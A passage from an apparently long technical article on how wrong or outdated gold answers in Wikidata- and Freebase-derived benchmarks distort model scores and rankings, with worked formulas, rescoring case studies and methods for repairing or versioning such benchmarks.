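or, rearranged, when r > d(1 − e)/e. In the example, B needs r to be more than 0.03 × 9, or 27 percentage points, and it has 35. The same two models would stay in the right order if fewer than 7.9% of the gold answers were wrong.

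| Share of gold answers that are wrong | r needed to overturn a 1-point lead | r needed to overturn a 3-point lead |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 49 points | Impossible |
| 5% | 19 points | 57 points |
| 10% | 9 points | 27 points |
| 20% | 4 points | 12 points |

A benchmark with few wrong answers can therefore reorder only models that were close to begin with.

### Random and systematic errors

If the wrong answers are random, models will rarely match them, so m is close to zero for every model. Every score then shrinks by the same factor, and the ranking does not change.

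On multiple-choice tests, a weak model will sometimes match a wrong gold answer by guessing. With k options and mistakes spread evenly over them, the chance of such a match, m, is (1 − a)/(k − 1), where a is the model's true accuracy. The observed score still rises with a as long as e, the share of gold answers that are wrong, is below (k − 1)/k. On a test with five options, such as CommonsenseQA, random errors would reverse the order of two models only if more than 80% of the gold answers were wrong.

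Errors are systematic when some models are more likely than others to repeat them. These are the errors that change how models rank. Adding questions reduces the effect of chance but doesn't fix the ranking, because new questions from the same source will contain the same kind of error.

### Why a model repeats a wrong gold answer

A model trained on Wikidata, or on a Wikipedia article that a bot copied into Wikidata, may match a false gold answer because its training text contained the same error. A model with old training data will also match outdated gold answers, which is why updating BoolQ would lower one model's score in *When Benchmarks Age*. A model may also have been trained on other questions from the same benchmark and learned their mistakes.

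Different models make some of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) looked at multiple-choice questions that two models had both got wrong. With three wrong options, they would choose the same one a third of the time by chance. Two related Llama models did so 97% of the time, and accurate models agreed with each other more than weak ones did.

Some of this agreement may occur because the models are right. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) tested 37 models on the more than 12,000 questions of MMLU-Pro, a general knowledge and reasoning test. All 37 models missed the same 160 questions. On seven questions, at least 36 models chose the same option that was marked wrong, and in six of the seven the gold answer was wrong or another option was equally correct. So strong models can also agree on an answer that differs from a faulty gold answer, in which case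 m is low for all of them and the ranking among them hardly changes.

### Near the ceiling

As models improve, faulty questions account for a larger share of the answers marked wrong. The share of all answers marked wrong is (1 − e)(1 − a) + e(1 − m), where e is the share of questions that are faulty, a is the model's accuracy on sound questions, and m is the share of faulty questions on which its answer is marked right. Only the first term counts errors on sound questions. The table keeps e at 10% and m at 5%.

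| Accuracy on sound questions | Observed score | Share of marked errors that fall on faulty questions |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 54.5% | 21% |
| 80% | 72.5% | 35% |
| 95% | 86.0% | 68% |
| 99% | 89.6% | 91% |

The best models also tend to have similar scores, so a smaller difference in m is enough to change their order.

Researchers have measured this effect on tests of image recognition, where people can check a label by looking. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) re-examined ImageNet-Hard, a collection of pictures that models often get wrong. Choosing questions because models fail them also selects for wrong labels. Of the best model's errors, 51% were on pictures for which the benchmark accepted no correct answer. When the researchers accepted the corrected labels as well, that model's score rose from 62.5% to 70.5%. Under corrected labels, one model also lost 13% of its original successes, because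 those answers named things that weren't in the picture. These lost points are the em term of the formula.

Rankings changed less. The old and new orders of the 103 models had a Kendall's tau of 0.90, so about 95% of all pairs of models stayed in the same order. But a conclusion can change even when rankings barely do. Before the correction, 22 image-and-text models did 3.7 points worse on the hard pictures than their results on ordinary ones predicted, and after it they did 2.1 points better than predicted.

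*Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) shows why the full ranking is so stable. Removing the mislabelled pictures from ImageNet, a much larger test, left the order of 34 models unchanged. When the models were scored only on the mislabelled pictures, correcting the labels changed their order drastically, but there were too few of these pictures to change the overall ranking.

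### InfoSeek before and after repair

The most detailed rescoring of a Wikidata benchmark is of InfoSeek, which pairs each question with a photograph. One question is about the height above sea level of a memorial park shown in the photograph. A system has to recognise the place, find its Wikipedia article and take the answer from the text, but the gold answers come from Wikidata.

*Identifying and Resolving Pitfalls of Knowledge-Based VQA Benchmarks* (Ma, Rayeed and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to compare the gold answers with the articles, and found that about 22% of the answers had no support there. For example, the gold answer for the height of the Wright Brothers National Memorial is 10 feet, but the article gives no height. Ma and colleagues also classed 47% of the questions as ambiguous, mostly because the questions didn't specify a place, the level of detail wanted or the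 exact quantity meant. "How big can this plant become?", for example, could be about height or width.

They then repaired the benchmark. They removed a question if two language models both found no support for its answer, which cut the total from 71,335 to 58,285. In the rest, they replaced answers that the article contradicted and added missing details to vague questions. They tested seven systems on the old and new versions of 1,924 of the remaining questions.

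| System | Before repair | After repair | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wiki-PRF | 44.9 | 43.6 | −1.3 |
| ReflectiVA | 37.3 | 38.1 | +0.8 |
| IBA | 34.5 | 42.4 | +7.9 |
| EchoSight | 30.9 | 37.2 | +6.3 |
| CoMeM | 24.3 | 23.5 | −0.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 21.4 | 28.3 | +6.9 |
| LLaVA-v1.5 | 5.8 | 6.6 | +0.8 |

IBA overtook ReflectiVA, and Qwen2.5-VL, a general model for images and text, overtook CoMeM. The other 19 pairs of models kept their order, but IBA came within 1.2 points of Wiki-PRF, which had led it by 10.4. Wiki-PRF's overall score fell because its score on questions with text answers dropped from 45.3 to 42.3, although it improved on dates and numbers.

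The reversal between IBA and ReflectiVA needs some caution. On 1,924 questions, chance alone could produce a gap of about 3 points, so ReflectiVA's original lead of 2.8 points may have been due to chance. IBA's later lead of 4.3 points is less likely to be. Ma and two of the same colleagues also developed IBA, which gained the most, but EchoSight and Qwen2.5-VL, which others developed, gained nearly as much.

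The comparison doesn't show how the unsupported answers affected scores, because the removed questions are missing from both versions. Those questions made up 18% of the benchmark, so the formula gives an estimated maximum score of about 82% on the original for a system that relied on the supplied articles. Ma and colleagues checked 100 of the removed questions by hand and found that model accuracy on them was zero.

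### Why rewording helped more than new answers

Ma and colleagues also separated the effects of the two kinds of repair. They used 664 questions for which EchoSight's top-ranked passage came from the right article, though not always from the right section.

| What the repair changed | Questions | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 353 | 60.1% | 75.1% |
| Question and answer | 241 | 34.0% | 45.2% |
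| Answer only | 70 | 44.2% | 44.3% |

EchoSight got about 80 more questions right after the repair, and about 53 of them needed only a clearer question because their gold answers were already acceptable. One of the other questions asked for the weight of a McLaren sports car without specifying dry weight, the weight without fuel and other fluids. The gold answer was 1,302 kilograms and the article gave 1,301, so the repair changed both the question and the answer. EchoSight then picked the right section of the article and gave the right weight. Overall, details missing from questions lowered EchoSight's score more than false gold answers did. However, the group of questions where only the answer was corrected is small, with a margin of error of about 12 points, so correcting answers may help more than the table shows.

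The missing details may also explain why some systems gained so little. ReflectiVA and Wiki-PRF use models with extra training for this kind of task, while IBA is built from ready-made models. Extra training can teach a model which reading of a vague question will be marked correct. A model that has learned this has a high m on ambiguous questions but loses that advantage once the questions are clear. Ma and colleagues did not test this explanation.

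Language models did most of the checking and rewriting. Two people then answered 200 of the repaired questions using the correct passages and matched the gold answer 91.5% of the time, so some faulty questions probably remain. The repair also reworded 76% of the 1,924 questions, so the result is closer to a new test than a corrected version of the old one.

The 22% figure also doesn't measure errors in Wikidata, because a fact can be true and missing from Wikipedia. The memorial may well be 10 feet above sea level, so the gold answer might be correct if someone put that question to a chatbot without restricting it to the articles.

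Ma and colleagues put a second benchmark, E-VQA, through the same process. Its answers come from Wikipedia articles. About 1% of them lacked support, and 59% of the questions counted as ambiguous. The repair reworded nearly half of the questions and changed 3% of the answers. No system's score moved by more than 1.2 points, and the ranking of the seven systems stayed the same. The share of questions that an audit flags therefore doesn't reliably predict how much the ranking will change.

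### Freebase labels on newspaper sentences

NYT10, an older test, measures whether a system can find facts in sentences from the *New York Times*. A program made the labels by assuming that if the knowledge base Freebase links two things, any sentence that mentions both states the link. If Freebase had no link, the program recorded that there was none. Most of the errors in the labels come from Freebase, and some systems are prone to repeat them.

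Both assumptions often fail. Gao, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Manual Evaluation Matters*, had people label 9,744 of the sentences and found the program's labels wrong for 53% of the pairs. *Active Testing* (2020) checked 400 random pairs and found 35 that the test wrongly treated as unrelated. It reports that automatic and human scores for the same system differed by over 10%, mainly because of missing entries like these.

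Gao and colleagues scored systems against both sets of labels. The scores below are F1, which combines the share of a system's findings that are right with the share of the facts it finds.

| System | Freebase labels | Human labels |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, trained on single sentences | 51.6 | 62.9 |
| RESIDE | 40.5 | 43.3 |
| RL-DSRE | 39.5 | 55.9 |
| PCNN with attention | 39.1 | 56.5 |
| BGWA | 37.4 | 54.0 |

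RESIDE fell from second place to last. BERT stayed first, but its lead over the next system shrank from 11.1 points to 6.4. The 6.4-point lead may still be overstated, because a BERT model had chosen 5,000 of the sentences that people labelled.

One of BERT's mistakes shows how m can become high. Given a sentence about Arthur Schnitzler writing a story set in Vienna, BERT predicted that he was born there. He was, and Freebase contains that fact, but the sentence doesn't state it. The Freebase label gave BERT a point for recalling the fact, although the test was meant to measure reading.

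An earlier manual check had produced a different result for RESIDE. In *Fine-tuning Pre-Trained Transformer Language Models to Distantly Supervised Relation Extraction* (2019), three people rated the 300 most confident predictions from each of three systems. RESIDE stayed slightly ahead of the paper's own system, DISTRE, as it had been under the automatic labels, while the score for PCNN with attention fell considerably. The two checks don't necessarily conflict, because RESIDE's 300 most confident predictions covered only seven kinds of relation, and its F1 score depends on many less certain ones.

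### Other rescored tests

The largest change in a score came mostly from faulty queries rather than false facts. DBLP-QuAD is a test made up of questions about computer science publications, and each question has a stored query. *Natural Language Knowledge Graph Query Execution* (2026) reports that the same system scored 17.5% on version 2.0 and 79.0% on a repaired version. Many of the old queries returned an arbitrary part of a longer list of results, so a system with a correct list could still fail to match. Saving one fixed set of results left the score at 17.3%, and only rewriting the queries raised it. The people who repaired the test also built the system, though they state that they worked from what each query was meant to do and ignored the system's output. They compared the two versions using only their own system, so the effect on rankings is unknown.

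*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* rescored every model after removing the 89 questions its filters had flagged, and its estimates of the leading models' sizes changed by less than 5%. But an earlier filter had already dropped about 15% of the candidate questions because a stronger model missed them and a weaker one got them right. That filter removes many bad gold answers, but also much of the evidence that could have ranked a weaker model above a stronger one.

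Two tests outside knowledge bases show that correcting labels can favour one type of system. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026), which tests whether systems can choose the meaning of a word in a sentence, kept each system's answers fixed and changed only the gold labels. The last round of corrections added 1.7 to 3.8 points for large language models but only 0.3 to 0.7 for systems trained specially for the task. *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024) corrected the labels in its test sets and scored nine models again. DeBERTa-v3, a smaller model trained for the task, dropped from second-best to second-worst. Specially trained systems may do relatively well on uncorrected labels because they have learned patterns in how people or programs assigned those labels.

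### Hallucination rates

A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact. Tests that count hallucinations often allow the model to decline a question, which changes the formula. Let h be the share of sound questions that the model answers falsely, and let q be the share of faulty questions that it declines. Then

measured hallucination rate = (1 − e)h + e(1 − m − q)

If a fraction e of the gold answers is wrong, a model that answers every question truthfully gets a measured false-answer rate of e. This matters most for good models, whose true rates are low. Suppose 5% of the gold answers are wrong, and a model answers falsely on 2% of the questions with correct gold answers and truthfully on all the rest. Its measured rate is 0.95 × 0.02 + 0.05, or 6.9%, but its true rate is 1.9%. A second model that did equally well on the questions with correct gold answers but declined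 to answer the others would get a measured rate of 1.9%. It would look much more reliable, although both models gave false answers equally often.

*Identifying the Achilles' Heel* (2024) describes HalluHunter, a program that looks for models' factual errors with questions made from Wikidata triples. It treats the triples as correct, so a model that contradicts a false entry appears to have made an error. Searching for model errors will therefore tend to turn up false entries too, as with the hard pictures. *HalluLens* (2025) found the same problem in the hand-written benchmark TruthfulQA, where some gold answers are inaccurate or outdated and the Llama 3.1 models lost points for contradicting them.

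Even a correct gold answer can inflate the measured hallucination rate if it is too short. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, compared automatic labels with human ones for 900 answers to questions from three well-known tests. Many automatic methods treat anything the gold answer doesn't support as a hallucination. If the gold answer is "Paris" and the model correctly adds the date the city became the capital, such a method may label the date a hallucination. For most combinations of judging model and answering model, telling the judge to look for false claims brought its labels closer to the human ones.

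Valjakka and colleagues define a hallucination as a false specific claim or a contradiction of the gold answer. Their annotators compared each response with the gold answer first and looked elsewhere only if that didn't settle the matter. A true answer could therefore count as a hallucination if it contradicted a false gold answer.

Wrong gold answers can also make unrelated models look related. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* treats two models as likely relatives if they often give the same wrong answer about an obscure fact. If the gold answer is false and both models give the correct answer, they appear to share a mistake.

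### Success rates in model editing

CounterFact, a test of model editing, uses Wikidata records to check that an edit leaves other subjects alone. A false record among these can lower the editing method's score. If 5% of these records were false and the model never preferred the false answer, the 75.4% that Meng and colleagues report on this part would correspond to 79.4% on the correct records, and their overall score would rise from 89.2 to 91.0. False records should have little effect on rankings, because researchers usually compare editing methods on the same model, with the same learned facts.

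The conflicts in *MQuAKE* are more harmful because they make a gold answer wrong only for a method that applies the edits properly. When all 3,000 edited questions of MQuAKE-CF-3K are used, the 998 conflicts that *DeepEdit* reported limit a perfect method to a score of about 67%.

The problem is worse if researchers edit 1,000 questions and test all 3,000, as Zhong and colleagues did. Conflicts then affect 265 of the edited questions and 1,772 of the others. If the gold answers to all these questions are wrong, a method that works perfectly can't score above 32%. A method that had no effect would score 67% if the model knew all the original facts, because the model's unchanged answers would match the gold answers to the 2,000 unedited questions.

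Zhong and colleagues tested two methods on the original and repaired versions, using the same language model.

| Method | MQuAKE-CF-3K, original | MQuAKE-CF-3K, repaired | MQuAKE-T, original | MQuAKE-T, repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MeLLo | 14.4% | 14.6% | 30.8% | 44.4% |
| GWalk | 36.1% | 57.4% | 46.4% | 54.9% |

GWalk, Zhong and colleagues' own method, scored more than 32% on the original MQuAKE-CF-3K, so it probably got some points by failing to apply an edit. It led on both tests before and after the repair. Its lead roughly doubled on MQuAKE-CF-3K but shrank from 16 points to 11 on MQuAKE-T, which doesn't fit their statement that repair makes the most difference to strong methods.

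As with InfoSeek, clearer questions probably account for most of the improvement on MQuAKE-T. The repair reworded every question, including 233 that had left out part of the chain of facts. Conflicting edits can't explain the gains, because this comparison applied all 1,868 edits at once, and in that setting only one question has a conflict.

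## Can such benchmarks be repaired or kept current?

Outdated answers are the easiest fault to repair. A benchmark builder can look up the answers again, generate new questions or put a date in each question. These repairs don't remove entries that were always false, because the answers still come from the same knowledge base. Finding such entries requires a second source or a human reviewer. Every repair also changes the test, so old and new scores are not directly comparable.

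| Remedy | Does it deal with outdated answers? | With entries that were always false? | With faulty questions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up answers on the day of the test | Yes, once editors have updated the entry | No | No |
| Generate new questions from recent changes | Yes, until the new answers age | Rarely | No, and it can add new ones |
| Check each answer with a query | Yes, if someone reruns the query | No | Some |
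| Put a date in each question | Yes | No | Only those that lacked a date |
| Accept more answers | No | No | Only right answers in other words |
| Compare with a second source | Yes, if the source is current | Yes, unless the source repeats the error | No |
| Human review | Yes | Yes, if the reviewer looks the fact up | Yes |

The first two remedies need a source that people keep updating, which rules out ConceptNet. Its edges also have no dates, so anyone repairing a ConceptNet benchmark has to rely mostly on reviewers and accepting more answers.

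### Looking up answers on the day of the test

*DyKnow* (Mousavi, Alghisi and Riccardi, 2024) uses questions without fixed answers. When someone tests a model, a program retrieves the current and all earlier values of each fact from Wikidata, with their dates. For Cristiano Ronaldo's club, the list included Real Madrid (2009–2018), Juventus (2018–2021), Manchester United (2021–2022) and Al-Nassr (from 2023). The model's answer counts as correct if it is the latest value, outdated if it is an earlier one, and irrelevant if it isn't on the list, whereas a single gold answer can't distinguish outdated answers from irrelevant ones.

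The test had 130 facts about the leaders of 47 countries, the teams of 28 athletes and the heads of 23 organisations. The program asked about each fact in three wordings and counted the fact as correct if any of them produced the right answer. These are the results for five of the 24 models:

| Model | Correct | Outdated | Irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 26% | 42% | 32% |
| GPT-3 | 42% | 47% | 12% |
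| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 57% | 35% | 8% |
| Llama-3 Instruct (8B) | 76% | 14% | 10% |
| GPT-4 | 80% | 13% | 7% |

All of these models are now old, so the figures mainly show how the method works. The dates attached to the answers also roughly indicated when a model's training data ended. For example, ChatGPT's newest answers were from 2021, and OpenAI had given September 2021 as the end of the model's training data.

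The main drawback of live answers is that a score depends on the day of the test. If ten of the 130 facts change between two tests, a model that gives the same ten answers, all correct the first time, loses 7.7 points. Mousavi and colleagues avoided this by marking every model against answers fetched on 18 December 2023. That made the scores comparable, but it also meant that the reference answers could go out of date. If Llama-3, released in April 2024, had given an answer that only became correct that January, it would have been marked irrelevant.

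The same thing happens whenever Wikidata's editors are late. If a model names a new office-holder before the editors have updated the entry, it appears to have made the name up. A vandal's edit can also become the gold answer if it is still there when the program runs.

*Harnessing Temporal Databases for Systematic Evaluation of Factual Time-Sensitive Question-Answering in LLMs* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared DyKnow's labels with five graduate students' judgements of 1,000 responses. The students agreed with 67% of the "correct" labels, 69% of the "outdated" ones and only 32% of the "irrelevant" ones. When the method also required the right start date, agreement on "correct" rose to 98%. The students apparently also considered the date, so many of the answers they rejected probably had the right name but the wrong date.

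The benchmark TDBench is built from tables with columns for start and end dates. It uses facts that have one value at a time, such as a country's president, and a program makes new questions when someone updates the table. For questions about the present, the program looks for rows without an end date. As in WikiFactDiff, a missing end date can therefore cause a former president to be treated as the current one.

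Updating answers by hand is expensive. Kim, Wang and colleagues report that RealTimeQA, which asked weekly questions about the news, stopped because of the cost. *OKBench* (2025) lists another hand-maintained test, FreshQA, with 600 questions and weekly answer updates. Newer projects try to automate the work. For example, *AraDynFact* (2026) generates Arabic questions from a chosen source, then uses a grader to check the facts, questions and answers.

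### Generating new questions from recent changes

A model may have seen a benchmark's questions, or texts that answer them, during training. Wu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *AntiLeakBench*, tried to prevent this by asking only about facts that changed after a model's training data ended. Their program works through a copy of Wikidata in five steps:

1. It takes all statements with the same subject and relation, such as Lionel Messi's teams.
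2. It sorts them by start date.
3. It looks for a new value that starts after the model's cutoff date. Messi's move from Paris Saint-Germain to Inter Miami is one.
4. It drops the case if the player has only returned to the old team.
5. It looks for a version of the Wikipedia article from after the change, and keeps the fact only if the article's summary mentions both Messi and Inter Miami.

The model then gets the question with the article. The effect of a late or mistaken edit depends on what the editor got wrong.

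| What happened in Wikidata | Result |
|---|---|
| An editor added an old transfer late, with the right start date | No harm, because the program goes by the start date |
| An editor gave an old transfer a start date that is too recent | The "new" fact may be in the model's training data |
| An editor entered the wrong club | A false gold answer, unless the Wikipedia check catches it |
| A player moved twice and editors had recorded only the first move | A gold answer that is outdated from the start |

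The Wikipedia check is fairly weak, because an article that says a player has left Inter Miami still mentions both the player and the club. A similar assumption produced many of the wrong labels in NYT10. AntiLeakBench did much better in a check by three graduate students, who accepted 96.7% of the answers to 100 simple questions and 97.3% of the answers to 100 multi-step ones. But they judged the answers against the supplied articles, so they would have missed an error that was in both Wikidata and Wikipedia.

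One of the printed samples was already out of date on 5 August 2024, the date of the Wikidata copy. It asks "What is the position held by Leo Docherty?" and gives "Minister of State for the Armed Forces" as the gold answer. Docherty took that post in March 2024 and lost it after the British general election that July. The answer is right for a model that has to rely on the supplied article, but it would be wrong if someone asked a chatbot the question without the article.

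Training data can still contain some answers to the test that Wu and colleagues call "strictly contamination-free", because news reports often announce a transfer or name a president-elect before the official start date. Even so, most models did worse on changes after their cutoff. In the multiple-choice version, Mistral-Nemo's share of correct answers fell from 91.0% to 85.5%, and its share of outdated answers rose from 6.4% to 13.3%, even though it was given the article containing the new answer.

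*LiveSearchBench* (2025) compares two copies of Wikidata and collects the triples that are new or different in the later one. However, a new edit can record an old fact. *WikiBigEdit* (2025) found that a large part of such edits concerned earlier periods, as did most edits in Shrinivasan and Razniewski's sample of footballers. Benchmark builders who need new facts should therefore select statements by start date, as AntiLeakBench does, though this leaves out every statement without one.

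Regenerating a benchmark also makes it hard to follow progress over time. *LiveSearchBench* has 300 questions based on changes in late 2021 and 300 based on changes in mid-2025, all generated by the same program. Two small models, each tested with seven methods, averaged 28.8% on the older set and 12.2% on the newer one. Search-R1-Base, a search system that was the best method for one of the models on the newer set, scored 44.9% on the older set and 18.8% on the newer one. Someone who saw only those two scores might think the system had got worse.

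The survey *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that such tests remain comparable "at the level of the benchmark objective". This is true only in the loose sense that both sets test whether a system can find recent facts. Scores can safely be compared only between systems that answered the same set.

### Checking answers with a query

The audit of 16 question sets led Zhang and colleagues to build a replacement, KGQAGen. It starts with a subject, such as the Nobel Prize, from Wikipedia's list of vital articles, together with about 15 facts linked to it in Wikidata. A language model, GPT-4.1, checks whether these facts are enough for a question that needs at least two steps. If not, the model selects which linked items to explore, and KGQAGen adds 10 to 15 facts about each.

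Once GPT-4.1 has enough facts, it writes a question, the answers, a list of the facts that support them and a SPARQL query. The program runs the query on Wikidata and compares the results with the model's answers. If they don't match, a smaller model can rewrite the query up to three times. If they still don't match, the program discards the question. The resulting dataset, KGQAGen-10k, contains the 10,787 questions out of 15,451 that passed this check.

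Zhang and colleagues checked 300 of them by hand and accepted 289, or 96.3% (±2.1). The 16 older sets averaged about 56% under the same procedure. The difference is probably real, but the comparison favours the new set, because some of the older sets had had nine years to become outdated and the reviewers of the new set were judging their own work.

A matching query shows that the answer agrees with Wikidata, but the answer may still be false. For example, from the Wikidata entry that credited the sculpture *L'Homme qui marche I* to its foundry, GPT-4.1 would write "Who created *L'Homme qui marche I*?" and give the foundry as the answer. The query would return the foundry from the same entry, so the program would accept the question. The check can catch an answer that GPT-4.1 invented or a query that doesn't work, but it can't catch an error in Wikidata because it uses no other source.

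Two of the 11 rejected questions had problems that began in Wikidata. In one, the entry for a company that makes flow meters gave its product as "flow measurement", which is an activity. In the other, an item had no English name, so the gold answer was "Q9397141".

Most of the other rejected questions should have failed the check. According to the paper's main text, the two sets of answers have to be identical, but according to the appendix they only have to overlap. The errors fit the appendix's version better. One question describes the general Wu Sangui, who led a revolt against the Qing dynasty, and its five gold answers include both Wu and the Qing dynasty. Another asks for an artist but gives the name of a painting as an answer.

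The rewriting step may also cause problems, because the smaller model is instructed to avoid filters unless they are strictly necessary, and filters limit a query's results to a certain date. A rewritten query could therefore return every office-holder on record and still overlap with the right answer.

### Putting a date in each question

A fixed snapshot lets other people see the data that the builder used. For example, the Wikidata part of *TIME* (2025), a test of reasoning about time, comes from the copy of 1 November 2024. Wikidata's ordinary download files disappear after a few months, so the builder should also archive the file, or at least the statements that the questions use.

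A snapshot doesn't keep a present-tense question correct, but a date in the question does. Here is one from WebQSP, in its original form and in two rewritten ones:

| Question | Gold answer | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Who is the president of Peru now? | Ollanta Humala, wrong since 2016 | Whether the model knows the current president |
| Who was the president of Peru on 1 March 2012? | Ollanta Humala, permanently right | Whether it knows who held office on a past date |
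| Who was the president of Peru on the date of the snapshot? | The president on that date, permanently right | Whether its knowledge reaches that date |

The second version no longer tests whether a model is up to date, since a model whose training data ended in 2013 could answer it. It is also harder, because a model may know all of Peru's presidents but not when they served. In tests by Kim, Wang and colleagues, eight models gave the current value of a fact 56.9% of the time on average, but gave both the value and its start date only 35.2% of the time. Some dated questions in TDBench also test arithmetic, such as one about a Brazilian president whose term ended "exactly four months before May 1, 2019".

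The third version, with the actual date filled in, is the best choice for testing recent knowledge. It becomes easier as newer models come out, so a builder has to add questions with later dates to keep it current.

Adding a date to a question takes very little work if Wikidata has the start and end dates. If those dates are wrong, the new question may be wrong too, as happened with the records of footballers on loan. Choosing a date well inside a person's term reduces the risk, because an error of a few weeks then makes no difference.

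### Accepted answers, second sources and reviewers

Many right answers lose points because of their wording. WebQSP's gold answer for the name of the Australian dollar is "AUD", so exact matching marks "Australian dollar" wrong. AntiLeakBench accepts every alias in Wikidata, which is easy to do but sometimes too loose. Its accepted names for the football club Inverness Caledonian Thistle include "Inverness", which is also the name of the city.

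Zhang and colleagues instead have GPT-4o-mini judge any answer that fails an exact match. This raised GPT-4o's score on FreeBaseQA from 90.4% to 95.7%, and GPT-4.1's score on KGQAGen-10k from 47.4% to 57.0%. They attribute the increases to correct answers that exact matching had missed, though an overly lenient judge would also raise scores. Neither method helps when the gold answer itself is false.

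A second source can find false entries, but only if it doesn't contain the same mistakes. Suppose that a share e of the entries is false, that the second source repeats a share s of those, and that it confirms a share t of the true entries. If the builder keeps only the entries that the source confirms, the share of false ones among them is

es / (es + (1 − e)t)

If 5% of a benchmark's entries are false, keeping only those that a second source confirms can reduce that share. With a source that confirms 90% of the true entries and repeats 2% of the errors, the false share falls to about 0.1%. If the source repeats half of the errors, 2.8% of the remaining entries are still false. Wikipedia may repeat more of the errors than its reputation suggests, because bots copied many of Wikidata's statements from it. For people and companies, an official website or a newspaper is a better check.

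Jiang and colleagues automated this kind of check. Their program searched Wikipedia, had GPT-4o-mini extract the answer, and searched the wider web if Wikipedia had too little information. It cost only about six cents a question, but about one answer in ten was inaccurate, so it is better at finding suspicious questions than at correcting them.

People still have to make the final decision, but few projects pay them to check every question. The check of KGQAGen-10k found 11 faulty questions in a sample of 300. If the rest of the dataset is similar, it contains about 400 faulty questions, and nobody knows which ones. *LiveSearchBench* is small enough that five PhD researchers could review all 600 questions. They approved the set, but the paper doesn't report how many problems they found.

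Reviewers can save time by starting with questions on which several strong models give the same "wrong" answer. This finds many bad gold answers, but it misses those that the models also give. Correcting only the errors found this way raises the models' scores without removing the points they got for matching bad gold answers. A builder should therefore also review a random sample of questions.

Reviewers also make mistakes. Zhang and colleagues rightly rejected a question asking which owner of the Turin Shroud was a dynasty, because three of its four gold answers were not dynasties. But their note on the question describes the House of Savoy, the one correct answer, as an individual.

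### Leave it, correct it or retire it?

The best argument for leaving a flawed benchmark unchanged is that its scores can be compared over many years. A researcher can compare a new system with published scores without rerunning the older systems, some of which may no longer be available. Errors that stay the same do limited harm to such comparisons, since most pairs of systems rank in the same order after the errors are fixed.

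Even an unchanged benchmark can hide progress between models or show progress where there is none. Suppose that 5% of its answers have become outdated, and that an old model gives 80% of those outdated answers while a new model gives 10%. If the two are equally good on the other questions, the new model scores 3.5 points lower because its knowledge is more recent. Contamination can instead raise newer models' scores, because they are more likely to have seen the questions.

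It usually makes sense to keep the old version of a benchmark for checking published results and release the corrected one under a new version number. *OKBench* gives each version of its test a unique signature, so readers can tell which one a score belongs to. *DeepFact* (2026), a project on checking AI-written research reports, treats the gold answers as open to continual revision through audits, instead of replacing the questions.

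If a correction changes only gold answers, anyone who has saved the models' responses can mark them again with very little effort. Rewording questions takes more work because the models have to answer again, but in the InfoSeek repair it had more effect than correcting answers.

It is better to retire a benchmark than to repair it when its faults are so common that repairing it would mean writing a new test, or when they account for most of the best models' remaining errors. WebQSP probably meets the first condition, because about half of its checked questions were rejected, though it can still be used to test systems that search the old copy of Freebase. CommonsenseQA is a better candidate for repair, because people have already listed 29 faulty questions and few of its answers are plainly false.

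### What the dataset card should record

A dataset card is the page that describes a dataset to its users. For a benchmark built from a knowledge base, the card and the data files together should let someone else trace any answer to its source. Take the question "Who was the president of the United States on 1 March 2012?" A query that uses ranks and dates could look like this:

```
SELECT ?person WHERE {
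  ?person p:P39 ?statement .
  ?statement ps:P39 wd:Q11696 ;
             pq:P580 ?start ;
             pq:P582 ?end ;
             wikibase:rank ?rank .
  FILTER(?start <= "2012-03-01"^^xsd:dateTime)
  FILTER(?end > "2012-03-01"^^xsd:dateTime)
  FILTER(?rank != wikibase:DeprecatedRank)
}
```

It finds people with a *position held* (P39) statement whose value is President of the United States (Q11696). The filters keep terms that had begun by that day and ended later, and leave out deprecated statements. A query about the present would also have to allow for a missing end date. The full record for the question would contain the following:

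| What to record | Example | What others can check with it |
|---|---|---|
| Snapshot date and file hash | The date of the Wikidata copy, and a short code computed from the file | Whether they have the same data |
| Entry identifiers | Q76 (Barack Obama), P39, Q11696, and the identifier of the statement itself | Which entry the question came from |
| Rank and qualifiers | Normal rank; start 20 January 2009, end 20 January 2017 | Whether the answer fits the date in the question |
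| Query | The one above | Whether a rerun gives the same answer |
| Source and licence of each item | Wikidata, CC0; for a ConceptNet edge, the contents of its licence field | What they owe when they reuse it |
| Correction log | Date, old and new answer, reason, evidence | Which version a published score refers to |

Recent benchmarks already record some of this information. *LiveSearchBench* logs hashes and times for its snapshots, and Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 produce a query and a list of supporting facts, with identifiers, for each question. AntiLeakBench's sample record includes the property's identifier and the old and new values, but not the start date or the rank. The builder's program already handles most of this information, so saving it takes little more than disk space.

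The correction log takes more work, because someone has to find out why each answer was wrong. The reason determines what else needs fixing. If the entry was always false, the builder should also correct it in Wikidata, or the next version of the benchmark will probably contain it again. If the answer is outdated, other questions about the same office or team may be outdated too. If a template caused the error, it may affect every question made from that template.
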